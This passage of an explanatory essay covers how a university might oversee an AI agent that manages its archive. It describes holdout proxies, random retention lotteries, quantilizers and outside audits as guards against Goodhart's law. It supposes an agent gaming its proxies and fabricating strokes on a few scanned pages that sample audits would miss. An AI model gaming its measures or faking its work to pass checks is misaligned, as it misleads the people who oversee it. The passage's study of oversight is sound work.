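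Garrabrant also suggests selecting with one proxy and holding back another to check the results. Keeping a proxy secret can stop people from gaming it, though he doubts this would work against a superintelligent AI. Secrecy is also awkward for a public archive, which may have to explain why it destroyed something.

A third precaution is to keep some items at random, regardless of their scores. If the agent is about to discard 100,000 low-scoring files, it could pick 1,000 by lottery and keep them for thirty years. If nobody finds anything valuable among them, the university can be about 95% confident that less than 0.3% of the discarded files would have proved valuable in that time. If people find 20 valuable files, then about 2% of the discarded files would probably have proved valuable too, and somebody should change the rule for discarding them.

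The lottery uses 1% of the storage that discarding would otherwise save, but it rescues only about 1% of what the rule wrongly discards. It measures the rule's mistakes but gives little protection to the owner of a unique file. The agent has to describe the items the lottery keeps as well as it describes everything else in the catalogue, because otherwise people will not find them and the test will not reveal the mistakes.

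Random choice can also show whether people ignore datasets because they are worthless or because they are hard to find. The agent could take 1,000 unused datasets, write good descriptions for a random 500, and wait five years. If people use 40 of those and 10 of the others, the descriptions caused the difference. Ebanks and Jain's model raised the share of datasets with metadata links to other disciplines from 58.5% to 63.2%, but a link in a catalogue is another proxy. A similar experiment could test whether the links lead anyone to use the data.

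The agent can also optimise less. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that optimising too hard takes an agent outside the range where the proxy works, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and that "typical" choices avoid this. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design based on this idea, called a quantilizer, which ranks a set of ordinary options by score and picks at random from the top few per cent instead of taking the best.

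Suppose the agent has 1,000 preservation plans of the kind that archivists normally write, and the one that scores highest is a disaster. An agent that maximises the score will choose it every time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% will choose it 1 time in 100. In general, a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it would be if the agent chose at random from all the plans.

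This safety lowers the expected score. If the scores are normally distributed, the average plan in the top 10% is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of the thousand is about 3.24 above it. The remaining risk also adds up, so an agent that makes a hundred such choices has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. A quantilizer's options also reflect the habits of the people whose plans it starts from. If archivists have always treated unreadable letters as rubbish, most of the plans it chooses from will do the same.

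Finally, the university can have outside auditors check the numbers. The auditors should choose items at random themselves and examine the objects rather than the agent's reports. They could compare 300 original letters with their scans, which would take one person about two weeks at 15 minutes a letter. Like the sample checks for unusable files, this would probably miss an agent that had invented strokes on only a handful of pages.

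Auditors can more easily check whether a measure is accurate than whether it is the right one. The investigators in Florida could prove that Chuck Finley did not exist, but that did not settle whether the library should have kept *Cannery Row*. To decide that, the county would have had to ask its librarians, whose judgement the software often overrode.
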